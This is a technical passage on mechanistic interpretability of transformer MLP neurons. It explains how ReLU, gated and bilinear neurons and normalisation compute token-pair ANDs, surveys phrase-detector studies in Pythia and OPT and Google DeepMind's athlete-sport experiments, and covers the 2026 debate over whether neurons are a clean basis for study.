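The normalisation step just before the MLP is one source of such a term. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) separates this step into linear and non-linear parts. Subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and applying the learned scale and shift are linear operations, which researchers can merge into the neighbouring weights. Only the division by the standard deviation σ, which depends on both tokens, is non-linear. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction but keeps a similar division.

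For example, suppose that before the division a neuron's weighted sum is 2 for the pair, 1 for either token alone and 0 for neither, and that the bias is zero. If "Michael" and "Jordan" have unusually long vectors, σ² might be 3 for the pair, 2 for one token and 1 for neither. The outputs are then 1.15, 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the excess is -0.26. If the two vectors are unusually short, σ² might be 1 for the pair, 2 for one token and 3 for neither. The outputs are then 2, 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the excess is +0.59. The same neuron is closer to an OR in the first case and an AND in the second, although the ReLU leaves every value unchanged in both.

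Normalisation can separate XOR even without an activation function, as Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*. In their construction, a linear map turns each input into a point with two coordinates. The first is (A - B)/√2, which is 0 when both tokens or neither are present and ±0.71 when only one is. The second is always 0.5. Rescaling every point to length 1 changes the second coordinate to 1 when both tokens or neither are present and to 0.58 when only one is. A weighted sum that uses only this coordinate therefore has an excess of 0.85. Ni and colleagues also prove that, with enough layers of this kind, three neurons per layer can assign any labels to any finite set of inputs.

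Trained models may make little use of this ability. Baroni and colleagues removed the division from GPT-2 models of four sizes by replacing σ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, while they continued training. On filtered text, the prediction loss was only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's. However, the other weights could adapt during this training, so the experiment does not show how much the original models relied on normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Small, treating the final normalisation as a fixed scaling made estimates of attention heads' direct effects wrong by about half the effects' size on average.

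Researchers can measure the excess twice, once normally and once with σ fixed at its average over all the names. The difference between the two measurements shows how much of the excess comes from dividing by σ.

### Gated neurons

The convexity result applies even less to gated neurons. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced the versions that many language models now use. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them, the gate, through an activation function, and then multiplies the two. In SwiGLU this function is Swish, a smooth curve much like GELU. Gated neurons have extra weights, so a layer with the same number of parameters has a third fewer neurons. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU.

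The algebra is simplest for a bilinear neuron, which omits the activation function and only multiplies the two sums:

output = (g0 + g1×A + g2×B) × (h0 + h1×A + h2×B)

Here g1 and h1 are the amounts that "Michael" adds to the gate and to the second sum, g2 and h2 are the amounts that "Jordan" adds, and g0 and h0 are constants. When we multiply out the brackets, the terms that contain only A or only B cancel in the excess. The terms with both remain:

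excess = g1×h2 + g2×h1

The first cross term multiplies Michael's effect on the gate by Jordan's effect on the second sum, and the second cross term swaps the two names. Since all four effects can be positive or negative, the excess can be too. The formula still holds exactly in a crossed table of names, with each effect measured relative to the average over the other names.

Some choices of weights produce exact gates, including two that a ReLU neuron cannot compute:

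| Gate | Second sum | Michael Jordan | Only one of the tokens | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 (AND) |
| A + B | 1.5 - 0.5A - 0.5B | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 (OR) |
| A + B | 2 - A - B | 0 | 1 | 0 | -2 (XOR) |

The gate is never negative in these examples, so applying a ReLU to it would change nothing. Swish approximates a ReLU as closely as desired if the gate's weights are multiplied by a large enough factor and the second sum's weights are divided by the same factor, so a SwiGLU neuron can approximate all three behaviours. The AND needs no threshold, because a missing token makes one of the factors zero.

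*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) derives the general version for inputs made up of any number of features. A bilinear layer's output is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features, whereas in a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) collects these terms for each neuron in an interaction matrix, which researchers can calculate from the weights. If the layer's input is additive, they could in principle calculate the excess for every token pair without running the model on any text.

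With an activation function on the gate, this is no longer exact, and the neuron's behaviour depends largely on how much the weights of the two sums differ. If the weights are the same, the output is close to a squared ReLU, which again rules out an OR. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the two sets of weights in twelve models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In most neurons the two weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, so their weights don't rule out an OR.

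A neuron with perpendicular weight vectors may still detect one thing rather than a combination of two different tokens. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in OLMo-7B whose two weight vectors are nearly perpendicular but appear to detect the same thing, which they call double checking. One such neuron promotes the word "well" when both sums indicate that "well" is a likely next word, for instance after "Oh". This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Requiring two positive sums narrows the range of inputs that activate the neuron. The examples are all from late layers, and the researchers chose them because they seemed easy to interpret.

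The twelve models also contain many neurons that look more like an AND of two different things. Gerstner and Schütze call them conditional enrichment neurons. The second sum detects a direction that the neuron also writes to the stream, while the gate detects something unrelated. The neuron strengthens that direction only if what the gate detects is present. In Llama-3.2-3B, about half of all neurons in layers 7 to 11 write in a direction similar to one they detect, and most of those are conditional enrichment neurons. The classification uses only the weights, so it does not show whether any of the gates detect a previous token.

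Swish also dips below zero, so a slightly negative gate reverses the sign of the output. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that normally suppresses the word "again" but promotes it when the gate is weakly negative. Such a reversal could turn a positive excess into a negative one in a different context.

### One neuron for several names

So far each neuron has detected a single pair, but there are too many names for that to be practical. Google DeepMind considers a neuron that detects both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. If a ReLU neuron has a weight of 1 for each of the four tokens and a bias of -1, it outputs 1 for both players, but also for the invented names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The neuron computes (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), whereas detecting only the two players would require (Michael AND Jordan) OR (Tim AND Duncan).

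Other weights can shift the unwanted output from one invented name to the other, but they can't reduce the total. The invented names' pre-activations add up to the same total as the real names', by the four-name identity. A ReLU never outputs less than its pre-activation, so the invented names' outputs add up to at least as much as the real names' outputs. For example, if "Michael" and "Duncan" have weights of 1.5 and "Tim" and "Jordan" have weights of 0.5, the output is still 1 for each real name, but it falls to 0 for Tim Jordan and rises to 2 for Michael Duncan. This does no harm if the name Michael Duncan never appears in the text.

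The problem grows with the number of names. Suppose the neuron is active for n people with no first names or surnames in common. Their names can be recombined into n² - n invented ones, or 90 for ten people. The average pre-activation is the same for the real and invented names, and since ReLU is convex, the neuron's average output is at least as high on the invented names as on the real ones. The neuron therefore cannot single out these people alone, although a group of neurons that respond to different sets of names might.

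A gated neuron can avoid the mix-up for two names. Let the gate be Michael + Duncan and the second sum Tim + Jordan, where each name stands for 1 if its token is present in the right position and 0 otherwise:

output = (Michael + Duncan) × (Tim + Jordan)

Both factors are 1 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The second factor is zero for Michael Duncan, and the first is zero for Tim Jordan. Names with only one of the four tokens, such as Michael Smith, also give zero, so the neuron responds only to the two players. If we add Keith Smith in the same way, with "Keith" in the gate and "Smith" in the second sum, the neuron also responds to Keith Jordan and Michael Smith. That makes two false matches, compared with six for a ReLU neuron with equal weights. Pythia's neurons have no gate, so the model in the athlete experiments cannot use this method.

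## What token and phrase detectors have been found in real models?

Most searches for neurons that detect particular tokens or phrases date from 2023 and used models that are now old. None of them calculated the non-linear excess, and each covers only some of the four conditional activations. A "detector" in these studies may therefore be an AND, a plain sum, or a neuron that ignores the previous token.

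### Compound words in Pythia

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that recognise 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something quite different when they appear separately. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to a few neurons. Training a one-neuron probe amounts to finding the neuron that best separates the phrase from the comparison texts. For a phrase XY, the comparison texts contained pairs with the same first word (XZ) or the same second word (WY). A neuron for "security" would fail this test because it would also fire on "national security".

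For each phrase, the team found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from both kinds of near miss. This doesn't show that the neurons compute an AND, because a cut-off can also separate a pair from its near misses when a neuron only adds the effects of the two words. The sizes of the outputs are more informative. For "social security", the team shows three neurons in one layer that stay mostly inactive when only one of the words is present. If a neuron's outputs for each word alone are both near zero, the excess is roughly its output on the phrase plus the baseline. GELU never falls below about -0.17, so the baseline can't cancel a sizeable output on the phrase, and the excess must be positive.

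On a wider range of text, these neurons also fire on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words that start with "Schönhe". Reading only those 20 examples would miss most of what the neuron responds to. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, meaning they detected their phrase more reliably than they excluded other text.

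The model can still recover a phrase by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each output 1 on "social security" and up to 2 on other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. When Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of their three neurons, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed. The excesses of the individual neurons also add, so three weak ANDs combine into a stronger one.

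Token pairs are well suited to this kind of superposition. Exactly one pair ends at each position in a text, so two different pairs never use the same neurons at the same position.

The team also found indirect evidence in the weights. In an idealised model of phrase detection in superposition, neurons need large input weights and large negative biases. Across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, this combination was much more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers. A large negative bias gives a neuron a high threshold, which it needs to avoid activating on only one token of a pair. But a neuron that detects a single rare token also needs a threshold to stay inactive on other tokens, so the weights alone don't identify pair detectors.

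### Single tokens in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons with a much narrower set of triggers. They studied OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero, and researchers don't have to choose a cut-off. Using more than 5 million tokens of text, the team identified token detectors in three steps:

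1. Select neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Check that the remaining tokens together still account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

The second step removes tokens that activate the neuron only in certain contexts, and the third removes neurons that often fire on something else. In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons pass, about 0.2% of its MLP neurons. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title".

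If a token detector's output on "Jordan" is the same after every first name, its excess is zero for every pair. But the definition of a token detector depends only on whether the neuron is active, not how strongly. A neuron that outputs 3 on "Michael Jordan", 1 on "Jordan" after any other name and 0 otherwise would count as a detector of "Jordan", but its excess for "Michael Jordan" is 3 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 2. Some of the 5,351 neurons may therefore also carry information about the previous token.

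Most tokens have no detector. In the 66B model, each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, and all layers together cover somewhat more than 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 in the vocabulary. Each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not.

Voita and colleagues also examined what these neurons write to the residual stream. A "weather" detector in layer 5 of the 66B model promotes likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions", but it also suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors write in a direction that points away from the tokens they detect. The researchers conclude that the model actively removes the current token's identity after using it, rather than only adding other information on top of it.

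In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a larger sample of 20 million tokens. These neurons may be useless, or they may detect something too rare to occur in the sample, such as the name of a little-known person.

The results also depend on the design of the model. The 350M version of OPT normalises the residual stream after each attention or MLP step, while the other versions do so before. The 350M version has no dead neurons, and its neurons respond to a much wider range of tokens.

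### Longer phrases in OPT

Voita and colleagues used the same kind of definition for longer phrases. If a neuron is active at some position, the n tokens ending there count as an n-gram that triggers it. A neuron is a trigram detector if at most 50 trigrams together account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires on at least 95% of the occurrences of each one.

Larger models have more trigram detectors, and the number of trigrams with a detector rises sharply at 30 billion parameters. The team reports how many different token pairs account for each neuron's activations, but it explicitly defines detectors only for single tokens and trigrams.

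The trigram criterion lacks Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with the same last token in other contexts. Suppose a rare token occurs 40 times in the sample, each time after a different pair of tokens. A neuron that fires on this token regardless of context then has 40 triggering trigrams and fires on all of them, so it counts as a trigram detector even though it ignores the first two tokens. The counts may therefore include neurons that detect a rare word, or only the last two tokens of a phrase.

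The criterion also excludes neurons such as number 111 in Pythia 70M, which fire on too many unrelated phrases. A model could have few trigram detectors by this definition and still recognise many phrases using shared neurons.

### Finding the context a neuron needs

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) started from the neurons instead of a list of phrases. It studied a six-layer model with the altered activation function from *Softmax Linear Units*. For each neuron, the program takes the 20 training texts that activate it most and finds the token where the activation peaks. It then looks for the shortest stretch of text before this token that keeps the activation at at least half its original level. It replaces each remaining token with padding to see how far the activation drops. Finally, it tries likely substitutes for the important tokens and keeps those that still activate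 the neuron.

The result is a graph of token sequences that activate the neuron. One neuron in layer 1 fires on "except" if one of several particular tokens, such as "everyone", comes before it. In the "Michael Jordan" example, this would correspond to a set of first names combined with a single surname. On texts the program had not used, the graphs predicted neurons' activations better than two simpler methods did.

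The procedure tests "except" without "everyone", but doesn't test "everyone" before other words. A neuron might output 10 on "everyone except", 4 on "except" after other words, 6 on "everyone" followed by other words, and 0 otherwise. Removing "everyone" cuts the activation from 10 to 4, which is less than half, so the program would keep "everyone" as necessary context. But the excess is 10 - 4 - 6 + 0 = 0, because "everyone" adds 6 whichever word follows it. The program can also miss a neuron's other triggers because it starts from the 20 strongest examples, as neuron 111 shows.

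### German phrases in Pythia 70M

These studies mostly observed when neurons fire, but Quirke and colleagues intervened in the model. They studied German phrases that Pythia 70M continues only when an earlier neuron, number 669 in layer 3 (L3N669), has detected German text. This neuron distinguishes German from English with an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 means no errors). When the researchers fixed its activation at its average on English text, the model's prediction loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

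The neuron affects next-token scores directly, through its output weights, and indirectly, through later layers. The direct effect raises the scores of common German tokens. To measure the direct effect, the team ablated the neuron while holding all later layers at their outputs from a normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but fixed the later layers' outputs to those from a run with the neuron ablated.

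The team then searched for trigrams that the model normally predicts well but predicts much worse without the neuron, mainly because of the indirect effect. To check that the trigram itself was responsible, not the surrounding sentence, they placed each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. This left 189 trigrams. These trigrams don't show how common such phrases are, because the team selected them for their dependence on the neuron.

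A language signal can switch a phrase detector on by raising the neuron's effective bias. Let A and B be 1 when the first and second tokens of a trigram, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 in German text and 0 elsewhere. A neuron that computes ReLU(A + B + G - 2) is an exact AND of A and B in German text but always outputs zero in English text. A researcher who measured this neuron only on English text would conclude that it ignores the pair.

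Pythia 70M probably doesn't use a separate neuron for each phrase. Quirke and colleagues describe late-layer neurons that recognise and continue the phrases, but note that the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons. Examining neurons one at a time could miss the mechanism, even though ablating L3N669 clearly disrupts it.

Pythia's public training checkpoints show how this dependence developed. The model learned nearly all the trigrams around checkpoint 10, about when the German neuron formed. Ablating the neuron barely affected the trigrams until about checkpoint 30. The effect then grew gradually, and by the end of training ablation more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. Without ablation, the model's performance on them improved only marginally over the same period, so it is unclear why it came to depend on the neuron. The researchers suggest that the German signal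 reduces interference, since text in other languages could otherwise partly activate the phrase detectors.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Because some neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, much of the field looked for other units to study, often the features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2026 several researchers argued that single neurons are more useful than this shift implied.

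Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, for example to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is similar to the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output vector instead of the neurons' activations, and this difference alone made the required sets about 100 times as large.

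The team also asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. One group represents Texas and another represents capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

This method can find neurons that matter for a phrase without showing how they combine its tokens. To estimate effects, Arora and colleagues hold each activation function's non-linearity fixed for the given input, which turns every neuron into a weighted sum of its inputs. For "Michael Jordan", the method would therefore give the two names equal credit whether a neuron computes an exact AND or a sum with equal weights.

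In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of these units have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

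Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that come to detect related text as they develop. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A phrase detector could therefore start by detecting a fragment of a word. It is harder to explain this way how neuron 111 came to detect "prime factors", "International Coven" and "Schönhe", but that neuron belongs to a much smaller and older model. Averages over a whole model may also hide what happens in a few early layers, where phrase detection probably begins. The unexplained 2% to 4% would be enough to fill one or two of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers.

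A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions predict when neurons fire in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a much easier comparison than the near misses used by Gurnee and colleagues. The description "the surname Jordan" would distinguish passages about Michael Jordan from random text very well, even if the neuron fired on "Jordan" only after "Michael".

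Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. A full account of how a large model handles one token may therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if most of them have a simple description.

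*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". A neuron can therefore respond to several unrelated phrases and still have a simple function, if the same output suits all of them.

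The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

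Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a compromise in which the residual stream uses superposition (holding more features than it has dimensions) but the MLP neurons do not. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also argues from the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, the shared phrase neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia would be an exception or would need a different explanation.

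### Where was the AND computed?

A neuron that responds only to "Michael Jordan" may have computed the AND itself or received it from an earlier layer. For example, if one neuron computes ReLU(A + B - 1) and writes the result to the residual stream, a neuron in a later layer can copy that result by reading it with a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.

| | Michael Jordan | Only one of the tokens | Neither | Excess |
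|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neuron, pre-activation | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Earlier neuron, output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later neuron, pre-activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later neuron, output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two neurons have identical outputs, so a sparse probe, a 95% criterion or a list of the strongest examples would give the same result for both. But only the earlier neuron's activation function creates the pair term. The later neuron inherits the conjunction in its input, which its ReLU leaves unchanged.

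A neuron's layer sometimes limits where its AND could have come from. In Pythia, the first MLP layer receives only the current token as input, so a neuron in layer 1 can't inherit a pair from an earlier neuron. It must have computed the pair term itself, unless the term came from normalisation or from attention weights that depend on both tokens. Neuron 111 is in layer 1, which makes it one of the better candidates for a real AND. Gurnee and colleagues also show compound-word neurons from layers 2 and 3 of Pythia 1B, and any of these could have inherited their selectivity from earlier neurons.

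In OPT, each layer mostly covers trigrams that earlier layers don't, which suggests that later trigram detectors are not just copies of earlier ones. Later detectors could still inherit their information from earlier layers, because several earlier neurons could have recognised a phrase together without any one of them meeting the 95% criterion.

The same uncertainty applies to the German phrases. Ablating L3N669 shows that later layers use its language signal, but earlier neurons could have detected the phrase itself, and the later layers could have only combined the two signals.

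Inheritance is especially likely for neurons that represent facts. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on the names of athletes in a particular sport, but most of them also responded to almost anything else related to that sport. Google DeepMind later studied a baseball neuron that fires on the names of baseball players. A basketball neuron of this kind could fire on "Michael Jordan" but not on "Tim Jordan" only because an earlier layer had already written "basketball" to the residual stream. Its excess would then be large even before the activation function.

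## Do the neurons that recall an athlete's sport compute an AND of the two names?

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team studying Pythia 2.8B tried to find out whether the neurons involved in recalling an athlete's sport compute an AND themselves or inherit it. They measured each neuron's excess before and after the activation function. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) gives an overview of the project. The team had hoped to explain the lookup neuron by neuron and say they fell short, but they are fairly confident that they refuted the simplest explanation.

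### A five-layer model inside Pythia

The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and each followed an example sentence about Tiger Woods and golf. The possible answers were baseball, basketball and American football, so the team used golf in the example to avoid favouring any of them. From a larger list of athletes, the team kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to exclude lucky guesses, since random guessing among three sports is right about a third of the time. Some lucky guesses may still have passed, and the model has no stored fact about those athletes' sports.

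Google DeepMind then worked backwards from the answer. The team used path patching, with prompts about athletes in other sports, to measure how strongly each attention head and MLP layer at the last token, "of", directly affects the final scores. Only a few heads had much effect, and most of them attended from "of" to the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20). It contributes to the answer directly and writes to the stream at the name's last token, where several of the other important heads read its output.

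Because a head transforms the vectors it attends to linearly, the team could multiply the weights of L16H20 by the model's output weights for the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football". The product is a linear probe for sport that needs no training data. The team used the probe to see how much of the model it could remove:

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
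| The layers before layer 16, then the probe | 98% |
| Layers 0 to 6, then the probe | about 90% |
| The same, with no text before the name and no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| The same, with the second MLP layer (MLP 1) fixed at its average | 81% |

The 100% in the first row results from the selection. With the text and attention removed but the layers up to 15 kept, the probe reaches 94% instead of 85%. The team stopped at layer 6 because each further layer added less and less. The team believes the later MLP layers mostly strengthen an existing sport signal.

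For two-token names, the first two layers reduce to the plain sum described earlier. All that remains after this sum is a stack of five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6, each of which adds its output to the stream. Google DeepMind gives the accuracy of this extracted model as 86%, where random guessing would give about 33%. (The 81% in the table covers names of any length, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

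The extracted model is well suited to this question because its input has no term that depends on both names, so any information specific to "Michael Jordan" must arise within the five layers, in either the activation functions or the normalisation steps. Its main drawback, as Nanda and colleagues point out, is that the five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, but the team studied only 1,500 facts. Many different accounts of the neurons could fit so few facts.

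### The single-step hypothesis

Google DeepMind tested a hypothesis called single-step detokenization, in which athletes share neurons. Each neuron would use its GELU to compute an AND for a set of athletes, such as (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), and write every fact the model stores about all of them. Each athlete would activate many neurons, in a different combination from other athletes. A lookup with a separate neuron for each athlete would be simpler, but it would not involve superposition.

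Each of these neurons is unreliable on its own. The neuron for Jordan and Duncan writes Jordan's team even when the name is Tim Duncan. The correct facts stand out only in the sum of many neurons' outputs.

Suppose 20 neurons fire for Michael Jordan, and each also fires for nine other athletes. Each neuron adds one unit to the sport of each of its ten athletes. On "Michael Jordan", basketball then gets 20 units for Jordan himself, and the other athletes who share his neurons add 180 units across all the sports. If the three sports are equally common, each gets about 60 of those 180. Basketball's lead over baseball is 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. If 80 neurons fire for each athlete, the average lead is 80 and the standard deviation is about 22. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

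The hypothesis makes several predictions:

- The neurons read the name tokens directly and write the facts directly. The five layers work side by side, and one wide layer could replace them all.
- Each neuron that writes the sport computes the AND in its own activation function.
- The same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete, because they all respond to the name and not to the question.

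The team didn't expect the hypothesis to be exactly true. It chose a strong form on purpose, so that experiments could contradict it.

### The excess before and after the activation function

To separate new ANDs from inherited ones, Google DeepMind subtracted each neuron's excess before the GELU from its excess after the GELU. The following examples use a ReLU to keep the numbers simple.

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Other first name + Jordan | Michael + other surname | Neither | Excess |
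|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AND, before | 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| New AND, after | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inherited AND, before | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Inherited AND, after | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Silent neuron, before | -2 | -1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -1 |
| Silent neuron, after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is +1 for the new AND and zero for the inherited one, even though the second neuron has the larger excess.

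The silent neuron doesn't fire on any name. Its pre-activation still contains a pair term of -1, because "Michael Jordan" lowers it by 1 more than the sum of the two names' separate effects. The ReLU outputs 0 for every name, which removes this term and raises the excess from -1 to 0. This change of +1 is the same as for the new AND.

Google DeepMind found a number of neurons like this, with a negative excess before the GELU and outputs all close to zero. To avoid counting them, the team clamped any negative excess before the GELU to zero. The silent neuron's excess is then 0 both before and after the GELU, so it no longer shows a change. The results for the other two neurons stay the same because neither has a negative excess before the GELU.

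A neuron can also receive part of an AND from its input and compute the rest. With pre-activations of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and -0.5, the excess is 0.5 before the ReLU and 1 after it. The method counts only the 0.5 that the neuron added.

### Only 23% comes directly from a new AND

For the experiment, Google DeepMind used its crossed table of first names and surnames. The calculation for one athlete has four steps:

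1. For every neuron in the five layers, compute the excess before and after the GELU, and clamp the first value at zero.
2. Keep the neurons whose excess increases.
3. Multiply each increase by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, which follows from the weights, and add up the products.
4. Compare the sum with the total excess that reaches the probe through L16H20.

The team repeated the filtering for each athlete, since a neuron might compute an AND for Michael Jordan but not for Tim Duncan.

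The hypothesis predicts that the two quantities in step 4 are about equal. L16H20 reads the stream through a linear map, so if we set normalisation aside, the total excess is

total = sum over all neurons of (direct effect × excess after the GELU)

The original sum of name vectors adds nothing to this total, because its excess is zero. If every neuron reads only the name tokens, each neuron's excess before the GELU is also zero, so the change equals the excess after the GELU. The ratio of the two sums should then be close to 1. This prediction also holds if athletes share neurons, because a shared neuron's excess for each athlete is smaller by the same amount in both sums.

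The part that came directly from new ANDs was correlated with the total across athletes but was generally far below it, with a median ratio of about 23%. The team considers this strong evidence against the hypothesis. Much of the pair-specific information about sport comes from neurons whose input already contained an AND.

This does not mean that few neurons compute an AND. Suppose a neuron in MLP 2 computes ReLU(A + B - 1), where A and B stand for "Michael" and "Jordan" as before. On "Michael Jordan", it adds 0.5 to the basketball signal and 1 to another direction in the stream. A neuron in MLP 5 reads that direction with a weight of 2 and adds its output, 2, to the basketball signal. The total excess is 2.5, but only the 0.5 comes directly from a new AND, because the second neuron's excess is 2 both before and after its activation function. The ratio is therefore 20%, even though the first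 neuron alone computed the entire AND.

The ratio also doesn't show what the later neurons add. In this example, the neuron in MLP 5 could instead read the basketball signal itself with a weight of 4. Its output would still be 2 and the ratio would still be 20%, but the neuron would only amplify a signal that MLP 2 had already computed. Google DeepMind notes that some neurons in these layers do amplify existing information about the sport, including a baseball neuron in MLP 5, and that such neurons should fail the test. A low ratio could come from a single AND step followed by amplification, or from a lookup that needs several steps. A low ratio does exclude the strict version, in which the neurons that compute the ANDs also supply nearly all of the sport signal that L16H20 reads.

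The ratio means little for some athletes. If a rare surname identifies the sport by itself, the model can recall the sport without a pair term, so the total excess may be close to zero, and dividing by it gives an extreme ratio. The team reported the median because the total, or the part from new ANDs, was sometimes zero or negative.

### How reliable is the 23%?

Google DeepMind warns against relying too heavily on this experiment. The test takes the difference between two excesses, each of which is itself the difference between two differences. The team also changed its mind repeatedly about how to set up the calculation, combine the results and filter the neurons. It describes many of these choices as subjective but says the results seemed robust to them.

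The filter in step 2 could distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a neuron detects "Michael but not Jordan" and suppresses basketball. Its excess is -1 and its effect on basketball is also negative, so their product is positive. The neuron helps to separate Michael Jordan from other people called Michael, and it counts towards the total. But the filter leaves it out of the sum for new ANDs because its excess decreases, which lowers the ratio. If the neuron promoted basketball instead, leaving it out would raise the ratio.

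Clamping is also open to question. The team points out that a neuron could use GELU's dip below zero to compute an AND, outputting zero on Michael Jordan and a negative value on Michael Smith and Keith Jordan. For example, if the pre-activations are -4 for Michael Jordan and -0.75 in the other three cells, the GELU outputs are almost exactly 0 for Michael Jordan and -0.17 in the other three. The excess is then -3.25 before the GELU and +0.17 after it. With clamping, the neuron contributes a change of 0.17, which is the excess it passes on. Without clamping, the change is 3.42, which is how much the GELU altered the excess. The team tried to allow for ANDs of this kind, but the ratio never came close to 1.

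Because of the clamping and the filter, the ratio is not a true percentage of the total, and the remaining 77% isn't necessarily all inherited. The gap between 23% and the predicted 100% is more informative than the exact figure.

### Cutting the connections between layers

The hypothesis also predicts that the five MLP layers don't depend on one another. Google DeepMind tested this by cutting the path between each pair of layers, ten paths in all. To cut the path from MLP 2 to MLP 5, for example, the team replaced MLP 2's output with its average in the input to MLP 5. The later attention heads still received MLP 2's actual output, so any damage must come from MLP 5 losing that output, not from the heads losing facts that MLP 2 provides.

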